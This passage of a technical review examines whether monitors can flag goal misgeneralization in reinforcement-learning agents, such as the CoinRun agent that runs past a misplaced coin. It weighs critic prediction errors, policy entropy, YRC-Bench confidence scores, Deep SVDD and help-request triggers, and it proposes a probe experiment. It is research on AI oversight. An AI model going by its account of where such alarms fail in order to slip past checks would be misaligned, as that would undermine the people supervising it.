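Assuming a reward of zero would fail in keys-and-chests, where rewards arrive during the episode. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and opening one lowers the estimate of future reward from 8 to 7. With the reward included, the error is 1 + 0.999 × 7 − 8 = −0.007. With the reward assumed to be zero, it is −1.007, so the alarm could go off each time the agent opened a chest, even though that is the intended behavior.

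The coin's reward, the critic's values and the error threshold also have to be in the same units. Langosco and colleagues trained with normalized rewards, so 8 and 5 are illustrative, not outputs of their critic. If normalization divides every reward by a constant c, the values and errors shrink by the same factor. With c = 10, the example's outputs would be 0.8 and 0.5 and the error about −0.3. A supervisor would have to divide the coin's reward by c as well, and set the threshold from errors on training levels in the same units.

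There is a precedent for using such errors to look for problems. *Understanding RL Vision* searched recorded episodes with generalized advantage estimation, which combines the errors from a step and the steps that follow it:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …, with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95

Unusually high or low scores pointed to an unexpected event or an inaccurate forecast. The search found the imaginary coin and a frame in which the network misidentified the crouching character as a saw. That mistake lowered the estimated chance of success from 94 to 85 per cent for one step, an error of about −0.9 on a scale where the coin is worth 10. It happened on a familiar kind of level and did not affect the agent's behaviour. The threshold would have to allow for such mistakes as well as for real dangers.

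The combined score is better for searching past recordings than for raising a live alarm, because about half its weight falls on the first 13 steps and it takes 44 steps to cover 90 per cent. It would also do little to detect an agent at a solid wall, where even an endless run of −0.008 errors adds up to only about −0.16.

### Disagreement as a trigger

A negative prediction error shows, after the actor has moved, that it chose a move the critic rates poorly. A supervisor with a copy of the game could check before the move by trying each action in the copy, recording the critic's value for the resulting state, and comparing the highest value with the one for the actor's preferred action. The CoinRun measurements imply roughly the following pattern.

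| Agent's position | Actor's preferred direction | Direction of higher value | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the misplaced coin | Right | Right | No |
| Just past the coin | Right | Right | No |
| At a permeable end wall | Right | Neither; value is at its peak | Yes |
| Beyond the wall | Right | Left | Yes |

The actor and critic agree when the agent makes its mistake, because neither responds enough to the coin. Disagreement between them could provide an early warning only if the critic had learned the intended goal better than the actor. Training the critic on levels with randomly placed coins might achieve this, but a designer who had thought to build those levels could also use them to train the actor.

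Small differences in value are another difficulty, especially in the maze. With cheese 50 steps away, a step towards it leads to a state worth 9.522 and a step away leads to one worth 9.503, assuming the agent then takes the shortest route. The gap is only 0.019, so a small error in the critic's output could reverse the order. The actor and critic might therefore disagree often, even on familiar mazes where the agent performs perfectly. A usable trigger would have to ignore small gaps and compare the rate of disagreement with the rate in training.

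### The maze and keys-and-chests

Before the maze team published its results, its leader, Turner (TurnTrout online), asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to forecast how often the actor's most probable action would also lead to the state with the highest value. The question covered three cases: decision squares in mazes with cheese anywhere, all squares in such mazes, and squares inside the top-right region of training mazes. Comparing the first case with the third would show whether the actor and critic disagree more often when the goals conflict.

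One reader gave an 85 per cent chance that actor and critic would agree on at least 75 per cent of decision squares, while another gave it 20 per cent. TurnTrout promised answers in a later post, and Mini and colleagues mention work on this agreement among results yet to be released. No figures from that work are known, so it is unclear whether the maze critic's estimate falls when the agent turns towards an empty corner.

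*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) offers some indirect evidence about the critic's value estimates. It studied the same maze network in a 15-by-15 maze without inner walls. The experiment put the cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away along the diagonal and compared the network's activations with and without the cheese. The activations differed most in the fully connected layer that feeds the critic, when the mouse was next to the cheese. The difference had shrunk considerably by the time the mouse was about four squares away.

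*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* interprets this layer as where the network mainly encodes the value of being near the cheese. But the actor also takes this layer as input, so the layer's response to cheese could affect the actor, the critic or both. The critic's last step is linear, so distant cheese, which changes this layer only slightly, can have only a limited effect on the value estimate. Nearby cheese could have a large effect or none, depending on the weights. The study doesn't report the critic's value estimates, which would settle the question. All its mazes were unlike those in training, so the four-square range may not hold in mazes with corridors.

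No critic measurements for keys-and-chests are known either. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* concerns the original Heist, in which up to three keys appear in a fixed order and each opens its own lock. That game has no more keys than locks, so even a full set of value estimates from it would not show whether a critic overvalues surplus keys.

The keys-and-chests critic could overestimate reward when keys outnumber chests. An agent with access to k keys and c unopened chests can open at most min(k, c) chests. Keys were scarce in training, so a critic could forecast reward well there by counting only keys. With ten keys and five chests, that critic would forecast ten rewards when only five are possible. This could be tested by adding a sixth key to a picture with five keys and five chests. An accurate forecast would barely change, but a critic that counted only keys would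 raise its estimate by about a fifth.

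## Confidence scores as detectors of unfamiliar levels

The critic's forecasts give no useful warning when the CoinRun agent passes the coin. The actor's confidence might still give one if it dropped whenever the agent met a level unlike those in its training. Researchers have tested this on Procgen games, including CoinRun, but they left the coin in its usual place, so their results concern unfamiliar levels in general. If confidence doesn't drop on an entirely new level, it is unlikely to drop on an ordinary-looking one where only the coin has moved.

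### Entropy in agents that knew four levels

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed using action entropy as an alarm for unfamiliar frames. They argued that good play usually means not acting at random, so training has to lower the entropy in the states an agent visits. Entropy should stay higher everywhere else. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is

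H(s) < H(s′) for every visited state s and every unvisited state s′

Sedlmeier and colleagues named their detector PEOC, for policy entropy out-of-distribution classifier. If policy entropy were always higher on unfamiliar frames than on familiar ones, a single threshold would separate the two perfectly, but they expected some overlap in practice.

To test it, they trained 40 CoinRun agents with PPO, each for 2.5 million steps on a different set of four levels, and kept the 8 whose return converged on the maximum of 10. Each agent then played its own four levels for about 30,000 steps and new levels for about 10,000. The test set combined a third of the familiar frames with all the unfamiliar ones, about 20,000 frames in total.

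The other familiar frames were used to train three detectors that look only at the images. One was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and gives a high anomaly score to images it rebuilds badly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, generate artificial outliers and learn to distinguish them from familiar images.

The entropy of the finished agents was a poor detector, with a median AUC of 0.63 (guessing scores 0.5) and a range of 0.52 to 0.76 across the 8 agents. The autoencoder and MO-GAAL had medians of 0.65, and SO-GAAL had 0.69. Sedlmeier and colleagues had also saved a copy of each network after its first training update. The entropy of these copies was the best detector, with a median AUC of 0.74 and a range of 0.71 to 0.78.

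Even an AUC of 0.74 would make a weak alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of familiar frames would catch about 8 per cent of unfamiliar frames at an AUC of 0.74 and about 3 per cent at 0.63. Real scores may have other shapes, which would change how many unfamiliar frames the threshold catches. For one of the 8 agents, the autoencoder identified more than 40 per cent of the unfamiliar frames with no false alarms. A novelty trigger has to work at low false-alarm rates, so the detector with the best AUC is not always the best choice.

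### Why an almost untrained network did better

After one update, an agent has had about 17,000 steps of experience and still presses buttons almost at random. It has not yet worked out what to do on any level, so its entropy can hardly measure whether it knows what to do on this one. When the scores z that the actor gives to n actions are all close together,

H ≈ ln n − ½ Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the scores across actions. With 15 actions, a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an entropy of 2.703 nats, and 0.08 gives 2.705. Nobody watching the agent could detect the difference, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a consistent difference of 0.002 nats is enough for a perfect result. The entropy of such a network is mainly a measure of how strongly an image activates it.

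The networks' random starting weights alone can't explain these results, because they would put about half the AUCs below 0.5, and all 8 were above 0.7. The single update probably made each network respond slightly more strongly to images like those from its four levels. The selection of frames may also have raised the AUCs. An agent that has mastered its own levels produces frames from all parts of them, but on new levels it may die early or get stuck, so more of the unfamiliar frames may come from near the start. In either case, the score would reflect what the image looks like rather than doubt about how to act.

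Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layers first learn general features of the images and later concentrate on the features that matter for play, which may be less useful for detecting new levels. This resembles the argument that the CoinRun network might discard information about the coin. Harmless choices, such as when to jump on flat ground, could also make detection harder, because a fully trained agent's entropy may vary more within familiar levels than between familiar and new ones.

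### From four levels to 100,000

The agents of Langosco and colleagues trained for an average of only 2,000 steps per level, while the PEOC agents trained for 625,000, enough to memorize each level. An agent that has memorized four levels can be certain about what to do there without having learned anything that applies elsewhere. This is when entropy should differ most between familiar and new levels. An agent with 2,000 steps on each of 100,000 levels has to rely on features that many levels share, such as the edge of a chasm or the outline of a saw. New levels have those features too, so its entropy should be about as low on them.

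The gap should therefore be smaller for the misgeneralizing agents than for the PEOC agents, and an AUC close to 0.5 on ordinary new levels would not be surprising. This is an inference, because Sedlmeier and colleagues left open how entropy behaves in an agent that plays new levels well. They saw great practical value in distinguishing the new states an agent can handle from those it cannot.

Almost every level such an agent met in deployment would be new, and it would play most of them competently, so a detector that did recognize new levels would raise false alarms on most levels.

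### A novice that can hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more recent benchmark, YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". It measures whether a confidence score improves the outcome, rather than whether it identifies new frames. An agent called the novice masters a set of training levels, then plays levels of a different kind. At each step, a coordination rule decides whether the novice or an expert chooses the action. In the Procgen games, the expert is another PPO agent, trained on the test levels.

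The rule's designer has access only to the novice and the training levels. The expert and the test levels appear only in the final test, as they would if nobody had foreseen the new conditions. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, calls this variant YRC-0 and describes it as unsupervised because the agent never interacts with an expert during training. The counts here come from the first version.

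The benchmark has 19 environments. Eleven are Procgen games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, three come from MiniGrid, and five come from CLIPort, in which a robot arm follows instructions in words. The team compared 23 methods, which appear to be three fixed rules (always ask, never ask, toss a coin), a random rule with an adjustable rate, five confidence scores, seven versions of an anomaly detector and seven versions of an oracle trained on the test levels.

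### Five measures of confidence

All five confidence scores use the actor's output for a single frame. The logits z are the inputs to the softmax function. A higher score means more confidence, and the expert takes over when the score falls below a threshold. The last three columns of the table give made-up examples with three actions.

| Measure | Formula | z = (3, 1, 0) | z = (5, 3, 2) | z = (3, 3, 0) |
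|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | max z_a | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Maximum probability | max π(a) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Margin | highest π(a) − second-highest π(a) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Negative entropy | Σ π(a) ln π(a) | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.79 |
| Negative energy | ln Σ exp(z_a) | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.72 |

(In their main text, Danesh and colleagues give negative energy a minus sign, which would reverse its meaning. Their appendix has the version shown here.)

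The first two examples differ only by an increase of 2 in every logit. Softmax cancels this increase, so the agent behaves identically, and maximum probability, margin and entropy stay the same. Maximum logit and negative energy both rise by 2. These two scores could therefore detect something that changes the network's features but not its action probabilities. They could also be unreliable, because training an agent to choose good actions does not directly constrain the overall level of its logits.

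In the third example, two actions tie. If they are different buttons with the same effect, the agent is about 98 per cent sure of what to do, but its margin is 0 and its entropy is higher than in the other examples. This could happen often in CoinRun, given the duplicate buttons that Keshari counted. Danesh and colleagues compute the measures from the unadjusted button probabilities. Duplicates hurt margin the most, but they raise negative energy.

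### Deep SVDD

The anomaly detector in the benchmark is Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). It trains a separate network f to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a fixed centre c, by minimizing the average of

d(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖²

over the training data. An input that ends up far from the centre counts as unfamiliar. The input can be the raw image, the novice's hidden features, its action probabilities or any combination of these, which gives seven versions.

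This objective does not keep unfamiliar inputs away from the centre. A network could minimize the distance by discarding most of the image, and then new levels would land near the centre too. This would resemble the feature collapse that van Amersfoort and colleagues found in image classifiers. A version of Deep SVDD that takes only the novice's features or probabilities also cannot recover anything the novice has discarded.

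### Setting the threshold without seeing the test

Danesh and colleagues collected confidence scores from 64 runs on training levels and tried 11 thresholds, from the lowest score to the highest in steps of ten percentiles. The second-lowest threshold therefore triggers a request for help on about one in ten of the frames used to set it. A trigger meant for rare emergencies would need a far stricter threshold, such as one frame in a thousand, which they did not test.

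To choose among the 11 thresholds, Danesh and colleagues simulated the test, using training levels in place of unfamiliar ones. A deliberately undertrained agent replaced the novice, and the real novice replaced the expert. For the real test, the team used the threshold that gave the highest reward in the simulation. They left out environments where the undertrained agent poorly imitated a struggling novice.

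This procedure favours thresholds that detect lack of skill. An undertrained agent fails because it hasn't learned what to do, so its action probabilities may well be spread out. The CoinRun agent that runs past a misplaced coin has learned its task thoroughly, and the rehearsal includes no agent like it. CoinRun and Bossfight were also the two games in which the method improved notably when the team chose its settings using the real expert and real test conditions. In most other environments, settings chosen in the rehearsal worked nearly as well.

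### An AUC measured in reward

Danesh and colleagues summarize each method by a number they call AUC, but it has nothing to do with the ROC curve behind the PEOC figures. Theirs is the area under a curve of average return against the price of help. On each step where the expert acts, the agent pays

price = α × (expert's average return ÷ expert's average episode length)

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always asks ends up with a return of about zero. The team tested each method at six prices, from α = 1/6 to α = 1, with 1,600 episodes at each, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples of 256 episodes.

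The following example assumes the expert averages a return of 8, the novice averages 5 on its own, and all episodes have the same length.

| Strategy | Return at price α | Area from α = 1/6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 5 | 4.17 |
| Always ask | 8 − 8α | 2.78 |
| Ask on 30% of steps and average 7 before costs | 7 − 2.4α | 4.67 |

The area depends on the size of a game's rewards, so 0.5 has no special meaning and areas from different games can't be compared. The example also shows that a good novelty detector can be a poor guide to when an agent should ask for help. A perfect novelty detector has an ROC AUC of 1, but if every frame in the test levels were unfamiliar, an agent using it would ask for help on every step and get the worst result in the table.

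### Results across the 19 environments

No method had the highest average in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, which surprised Danesh and colleagues.

One possible explanation is that agents get stuck. An agent with a 1 per cent chance per step of leaving a wall needs about 69 steps for an even chance of getting away. If an expert who always moves away from the wall acts on a random 10 per cent of steps, that falls to about 6 steps, although the agent might then walk straight back. Random requests for help have the advantage of not depending on the agent's confidence, which is high when it is stuck in this way.

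The confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, most clearly in Procgen and CLIPort. Several details of the comparison put Deep SVDD at a disadvantage. The team used a software library's default settings for Deep SVDD without tuning them. They also spaced its candidate thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest anomaly scores instead of setting them at percentiles. If 99 per cent of scores lay between 1 and 2 and a single outlier reached 11, thresholds spaced 1 apart would give almost no options between asking constantly and asking on 1 per cent of frames.

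Danesh and colleagues also give contradictory accounts of when Deep SVDD hands control to the expert. In the main text, it does so when a frame is far from the centre, which marks the frame as unfamiliar. In the appendix, it does so when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. The appendix wording may be an error carried over from the description of the confidence scores. If the experiments ran that way, Deep SVDD brought in the expert on the most familiar frames, and the 10 wins against it would mean little.

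The oracle is a network trained with PPO on the test levels, with the expert present. It is therefore not a fair competitor, but it gives an idea of how much better a coordination rule could be. Substituting the oracle's way of generating candidate rules brought substantial gains in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. In CoinRun, Maze and Heist, neither the confidence scores nor Deep SVDD came close to the oracle. They did so in only three environments: DoorKey and LavaGap from MiniGrid, and the Procgen game Climber.

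In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle did better when its input included the raw image than when it had only the novice's hidden features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is helpful and easy to extract, which would limit any alarm based on the agent's own outputs. But an oracle with the image can also learn which places on the test levels are dangerous, without estimating the novice's uncertainty. The result shows that the image contains useful information the oracle couldn't get from the novice's outputs, but those outputs may still contain signs of uncertainty.

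### Harder levels with the same goal

YRC-Bench builds its Procgen games on ProcgenAISC, the modified copy of Procgen from the goal-misgeneralization research, so the versions with displaced goals were available. But its appendix lists plain CoinRun, Maze and Heist, with easy levels for training and hard levels for testing. The hard levels have more complex terrain and less predictable elements. Danesh and colleagues describe no change in where the coin or cheese appears, and keys-and-chests is not on the list.

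A novice that fails on these levels therefore fails mostly through lack of skill. It hasn't learned to cross a wider chasm or solve a larger maze, and that difficulty might well spread out its action probabilities. The benchmark's CoinRun results concern the capability failures that Langosco and colleagues counted separately. They don't show whether confidence falls when a capable agent pursues the wrong goal.

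Danesh and colleagues recommend simple confidence scores for shifts that mainly affect the agent's behaviour and leave the environment looking much the same. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels, but it may not affect the agent's behaviour either, because an agent that ignores the coin behaves as it always did. A separate experiment that did move the coin compared several of the same scores and ranked some of them differently.

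### Detectors for faults and changed physics

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight anomaly detectors on a simulated spacecraft that has to land safely. The nine kinds of anomaly affected the agent's observations, their timing, its actions or the physics of the simulation. Several detectors accurately identified corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but all eight had difficulty with delayed observations and faults that depended on the agent's actions.

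None of the nine anomalies moves a goal. The eight detectors use the record of states, actions and rewards, but not the agent's action probabilities or value estimates. One of them learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and raises an alarm when its predictions are wrong. In CoinRun it would probably miss a misplaced coin, because moving the coin doesn't change how the character runs and falls. Apart from YRC-Bench, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such detectors on Procgen.

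Mittag and colleagues' scoring method would still transfer well. It compares anomaly scores after a fault begins with scores from a clean run at the same time steps, so that ordinary changes over an episode are not counted as detections. In CoinRun, this would mean playing the same level twice, once with the coin in its usual place and once with it moved, and comparing frames from the same position. Mittag and colleagues also measure how long each detector takes to respond, which neither PEOC nor YRC-Bench reports.

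Delay is a particular problem for detectors that combine evidence from many frames. One of the eight, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is some score for the current frame, ν is its usual average and k is a small allowance that stops the total from drifting upwards on familiar levels. The alarm goes off when g_t passes a threshold. If a misplaced coin raised the score by 0.2 standard deviations in every frame, with k at 0.1 and independent frames, a threshold of 20 standard deviations would give one false alarm in about 3,200 familiar frames. It would take about 160 frames to respond to the coin, whereas the CoinRun agent can reach the end wall in about 35.

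## Letting the CoinRun agent ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) moved the coin, which the studies of confidence scores on CoinRun left in its usual place. They gave an agent that had learned the wrong goal an expert to call on, and measured how often the pair reached the coin under different rules for when to call the expert. To their knowledge, nobody had studied help requests in a goal-misgeneralization setting before. Their study is still the most direct test of whether such an agent loses confidence early enough for someone to step in.

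### The weak agent, the expert and the trigger

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO, a weak agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played random-coin levels generated from 1,000 seeds. At every step, a trigger computed a score for the current frame. "Asking for help" means only that when the score crossed a threshold, the expert chose that one action, and the weak agent had control again on the next step.

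The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so the average reward divided by 10 is the share of levels on which the pair reached it. With 1,000 levels and a share near 70 per cent, chance alone could shift that share by about 3 percentage points either way. Differences between training runs may matter more. Trinh and colleagues describe only one weak agent and one expert, and Mukhoti and colleagues found that identically trained classifiers can have very different entropy on the same unfamiliar picture.

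To set the thresholds, Trinh and colleagues ran the weak agent on ordinary levels, recorded each score at every step and took percentiles. For example, a trigger might activate when the agent's highest action probability falls below the 20th percentile for ordinary levels. This method requires no knowledge of the test levels. It also partly corrects for duplicate buttons, which spread out the probabilities on both familiar and unfamiliar levels.

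The ask-for-help rate is the share of time steps on which the agent lets the expert choose the action. Trinh and colleagues set no penalty for asking for help, because the burden of providing it varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared triggers at equal ask-for-help rates and counted a trigger as better if the agent and expert together reached the coin more often.

Equal request rates can mean very different amounts of work for the supervisor, because the rate also depends on how long the agent spends on the level. An agent that makes four requests and reaches the coin after 20 steps has a rate of 20 per cent. If it makes the same four requests, misses the coin and spends another 300 steps on the level, its rate is about 1 per cent. The measure therefore makes help that succeeds early look like more work for the supervisor.

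Some earlier methods trained the agent itself to ask for help, for example by treating a request as an extra action with a penalty, or by predicting which states would be irreversible. Trinh and colleagues wanted triggers that someone could add to an already trained agent, and a supervisor of a misgeneralized agent would need the same.

### Confidence levels that barely changed

The first five triggers used scores based on the weak agent's action probabilities or logits. Three of these scores also appear in YRC-Bench: the highest probability, the highest logit and the entropy. The other two were the probability and the logit of the action the agent had just sampled.

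A trigger based on the probability of the sampled action is partly random. If the agent's action probabilities are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03 and the threshold is 0.5, a trigger based on the highest probability never activates. One based on the sampled action activates on 6 per cent of steps, whenever the agent samples one of the two unlikely actions. The expert then replaces an action that the agent rarely takes anyway.

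Trinh and colleagues expected the agent to be unsure what to do in an unfamiliar situation, and so to spread out its action probabilities. One of their measurements counts against this. With the threshold set at the *p*th percentile of its confidence on ordinary levels, the agent asked for help on very close to *p* per cent of steps on the random-coin levels. If it had been less confident overall on those levels, the 20th-percentile threshold would have produced requests on more than 20 per cent of steps.

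The same result gives a rough ROC AUC, the measure that Sedlmeier and colleagues used. For each threshold,

share of familiar frames flagged ≈ share of random-coin frames flagged ≈ p/100

An ROC curve plots the second share against the first. If the two are equal at every threshold, the curve is a straight diagonal and the AUC is 0.5. The median AUC for Sedlmeier and colleagues' fully trained agents was 0.63.

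This estimate is the closest thing to a published measurement of the agent's overall confidence with the coin out of place, and it shows almost no change. But the expert's actions changed which frames the weak agent saw, more so at higher rates. Confidence could also have risen in one part of the level and fallen in another without changing the total.

### Requests at the far wall

The weak agent did better with any of the five triggers than it did playing alone, even at very low ask-for-help rates, and there was no significant difference between the triggers. Trinh and colleagues found that the agent asked for help most often after it had reached the far right wall, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level.

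This could mean that the agent's confidence fell at the wall, or only that it spent a long time there. Suppose it takes 35 steps to reach the wall and spends 300 steps pushing against it. Even if it asked at the same rate everywhere, about 90 per cent of its requests would come at the wall. Trinh and colleagues describe it as asking repeatedly only after it gets there, which suggests that the rate did rise, but they don't report requests per step for different parts of the level.

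If the agent did ask for help more often at the wall, it must have asked less often elsewhere to leave the overall rate unchanged. With an overall rate of 20 per cent, an agent that spent 30 per cent of its time at the wall and asked on half of those steps would have asked on only about 7 per cent of the others. Neither account involves the agent losing confidence near the misplaced coin.

Trinh and colleagues suggest as one interpretation that the agent "realizes" at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. An agent without memory, like that of Langosco and colleagues, cannot register a missing reward in this way. A simpler explanation is that the agent was seldom at the end wall in training, so training did little to make its action probabilities decisive there. This explanation does not require the network to represent the coin.

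One-step help is also of little use at the wall when the coin is far behind. Suppose the expert always moves one step left, the weak agent always moves one step right, and the expert acts on a random share q of steps, with q below one half. In the long run, the chance of finding the agent at least n steps from the wall is

P(at least n steps away) = (q / (1 − q))^n

With q = 0.3, this is about 1.4 per cent for 5 steps and less than one in ten million for 20 steps. The real agent would do worse if its confidence returned as soon as it left the wall, because it would then stop asking for help. The gains from the five triggers therefore probably came from coins near the wall and from the few requests made earlier in the level. Some may also have come from help with hazards, which the average reward does not separate from help finding the coin.

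### Anomaly scores and random requests

Because the action-based triggers came so late, Trinh and colleagues turned to the anomaly detector Deep SVDD. They trained it on frames that the weak agent had seen on ordinary levels, using either the raw image or features from the weak agent's penultimate layer. They hoped that a coin in the middle of a level, which never occurs in training, would give a high anomaly score as soon as it appeared.

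Both versions brought the pair to the coin more often than the action-based triggers did. The version that used the agent's features was clearly better than those triggers, but the one that used raw images was only barely better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin is too small to stand out against changes in background, ground and monsters. A coin four pixels across would cover 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, or 0.4 per cent.

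The agent's features gave a better trigger than the raw image, which is surprising if the aim was to detect the coin, because the image certainly shows the coin and the features may not. A possible explanation is that the feature-based detector was not responding to the coin. It triggered requests for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the misplaced coin.

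They then tried a trigger that made the agent ask for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the frame. This trigger did significantly better than the action-based triggers and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, reports that the paper's answer to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization is "mostly yes", though current methods have substantial weaknesses. The "yes" applies to the expert's actions, which helped the agent, but asking for them at random, as the baseline did, worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain.

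### Better scores without detection

A trigger can raise the score without detecting anything because an expert's action is useful whatever caused the request. Suppose the agent will pass the coin unless the expert acts on at least one of the five steps before it. This is plausible where a single jump decides whether the character lands on the coin or flies over it. If the expert acts on a share p of those steps at random,

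P(help in time) = 1 − (1 − p)^5

If the agent asks for help at random on 20 per cent of steps, the chance of timely help is about 67 per cent. The chance falls to about 10 per cent with a trigger that has the same overall rate but makes most of its requests at the wall and asks on only 2 per cent of steps near the coin. The random trigger has no information about the level, but it does much better because it spreads its requests evenly.

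Trinh and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suspect that random requests bring the expert in more often at the beginning and middle of a level, before the agent can make its mistake. They do not report where in the level the random requests changed the outcome.

Beating an agent that plays alone is therefore a weak test of a detector. A better test is to compare it with random requests at the same ask-for-help rate. The anomaly detectors did about as well as random requests, and the five action-based triggers did worse. A detector that only matched random requests could still contain some information, for example if it recognized coins but also wasted requests at the wall. Trinh and colleagues examined the runs and found no sign of this.

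### Two policies trained on the test levels

Random requests for help worked so well that perhaps no trigger could do much better. To find out, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies that only decided, at each step, whether the weak agent or the expert should act. Both learned with PPO on random-coin levels. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the features from the weak agent's penultimate layer. Neither could serve as a real safeguard, because both needed the test levels for training.

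Both policies far outperformed every earlier trigger, including random requests. They also outperformed the expert playing alone on the kind of level it had trained on. One possible reason is that the weak agent was better at running through the level and the expert was better at reaching the coin.

The requests support this. Trinh and colleagues report how often each policy asked for help when the coin was present and when it was absent, presumably meaning on or off the screen.

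| Input to the policy | Requests with coin present | Requests with coin absent | Where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% | Consistently when the coin appeared in the middle of the level |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% | Near ledges, apparently regardless of the coin |

Asking for help carried no penalty, so a policy could have left the expert in control throughout. The image-based policy never asked for help when no coin was in view, which suggests that the weak agent was at least as good as the expert on those stretches. It made no requests even at an end wall with no coin in view, where the action-based triggers made most of theirs.

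The image-based policy also shows that a network rewarded for reaching coins can learn to detect them, even though each coin covers only a few pixels. Deep SVDD's training objective did not favor detecting the coin, because it treats a change in the background and a change in the coin's position alike.

The feature-based policy succeeded differently, by calling on the expert near ledges. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, where the agent has to choose whether and how far to jump. The expert's help there could land the character in the right place without the policy having to detect a coin. This strategy would probably fail if most coins were on flat ground, but Trinh and colleagues do not report such a test.

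### Does the network represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the feature-based policy's behaviour that the weak agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. This would explain why no trigger based on the agent's internal state responded to the coin. The conclusion also fits Langosco and colleagues' measurements, in which the critic was insensitive to coins, and the policy had a strong incentive to use any available information about the coin. But the policy's behaviour is indirect evidence, and some of the details are hard to reconcile with the conclusion.

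Trinh and colleagues do not report testing the features directly, for example by training a probe to detect from them whether a coin is in view. The policy's failure to use the coin shows only that PPO did not find a strategy based on it. If the features represented the coin weakly, or in a form that was hard to extract, the policy might have learned to rely on ledges first and then gained too little from refining its strategy.

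The policy asked for help more than twice as often when the coin was absent as when it was in view. This difference also needs explaining, because the policy would have asked equally often in both cases if neither the features nor the surroundings depended on whether a coin was in view.

Differences in terrain could explain this even if the features contain no information about the coin. A policy that asked for help on 30 per cent of frames near a ledge and never elsewhere would produce the reported rates if about 20 per cent of frames with a coin and 45 per cent of frames without one were near ledges. Position in the level could have the same effect, because frames with and without a coin come from different parts of the route.

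However, if coins were often on ledges, frames with a coin should include more ledges, and a policy that asks near ledges should ask more often when the coin is present. The policy reportedly asked less often. Perhaps the stretches before the coin came into view had even more ledges, or the features may carry some information about the coin and the policy may have learned to ask less when it was visible. Request rates for frames with the same terrain would help distinguish these possibilities, but Trinh and colleagues give only the totals.

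Evidence from other agents is mixed. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, which hints at a weak response to the coin, while Shah and colleagues found almost no difference. Layers other than the penultimate one may also represent the coin. In the maze network trained with cheese in a five-by-five region, a layer about halfway through clearly represents the cheese's position. A CoinRun network could likewise detect the coin in an early layer and discard that information later.

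Trinh and colleagues go further and suggest that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward. But the coin was the only source of reward, and the agent could ignore it only because running right was enough on every training level. The image-based policy was also trained with PPO, and it learned to respond to coins. The difference in training levels is therefore a better explanation than the choice of PPO, though another algorithm might still preserve more information about a redundant coin.

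### A direct test for the coin

Pairs of frames that differ only in the coin would settle the question, because terrain and position would be the same within each pair.

1. Save frames from random-coin levels in which a misplaced coin is visible, and render each one again without the coin.
2. Run both versions through the weak agent and record the features in every layer, along with the action probabilities.
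3. Train a probe on some of the levels to tell from the features whether the coin is there, and test it on pairs from other levels.
4. Repeat the test on the expert's network. If the probe fails there too, the method is probably too weak to find a coin that the network uses.

Guessing would be right half the time. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy above about 52 or 53 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance. The probe should be tried in both linear and more flexible forms, because the weak agent's last layer is linear but a separate detector doesn't have to be.

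The action probabilities matter as well, because a network can represent something without acting on it.

| Penultimate features | Action probabilities | Meaning for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Same with and without the coin | Same | No detector that reads this layer can find the coin |
| Different | Nearly the same | A detector could find the coin, but confidence scores would miss it |
| Different | Different | The agent responds to the coin, and confidence may or may not fall |

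The second row matters most to the dispute because it would mean that Trinh and colleagues are right about the action-based triggers but wrong about the limits of detectors that read the features. In that case, Deep SVDD failed because it gave the coin too little weight among many other variations. A researcher could check this by subtracting the average difference between the paired features and seeing whether the policy that reads those features changed its requests. Mini and colleagues did a similar subtraction with the cheese vector in the maze.

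Including frames with the coin in its usual place would add a further check, because the network might recognize a coin beside the end wall but not in the middle of a level. An average over both positions would then understate how well the network represents the coin beside the wall and overstate how well it does so in the middle of a level.

### Detector rankings that seem to clash

Trinh and colleagues found that Deep SVDD was a better trigger for asking for help than scores based on the agent's action probabilities. The same four researchers later built YRC-Bench. In its first version, Danesh and colleagues reported nearly the opposite, with confidence scores ahead in 10 of 19 environments.

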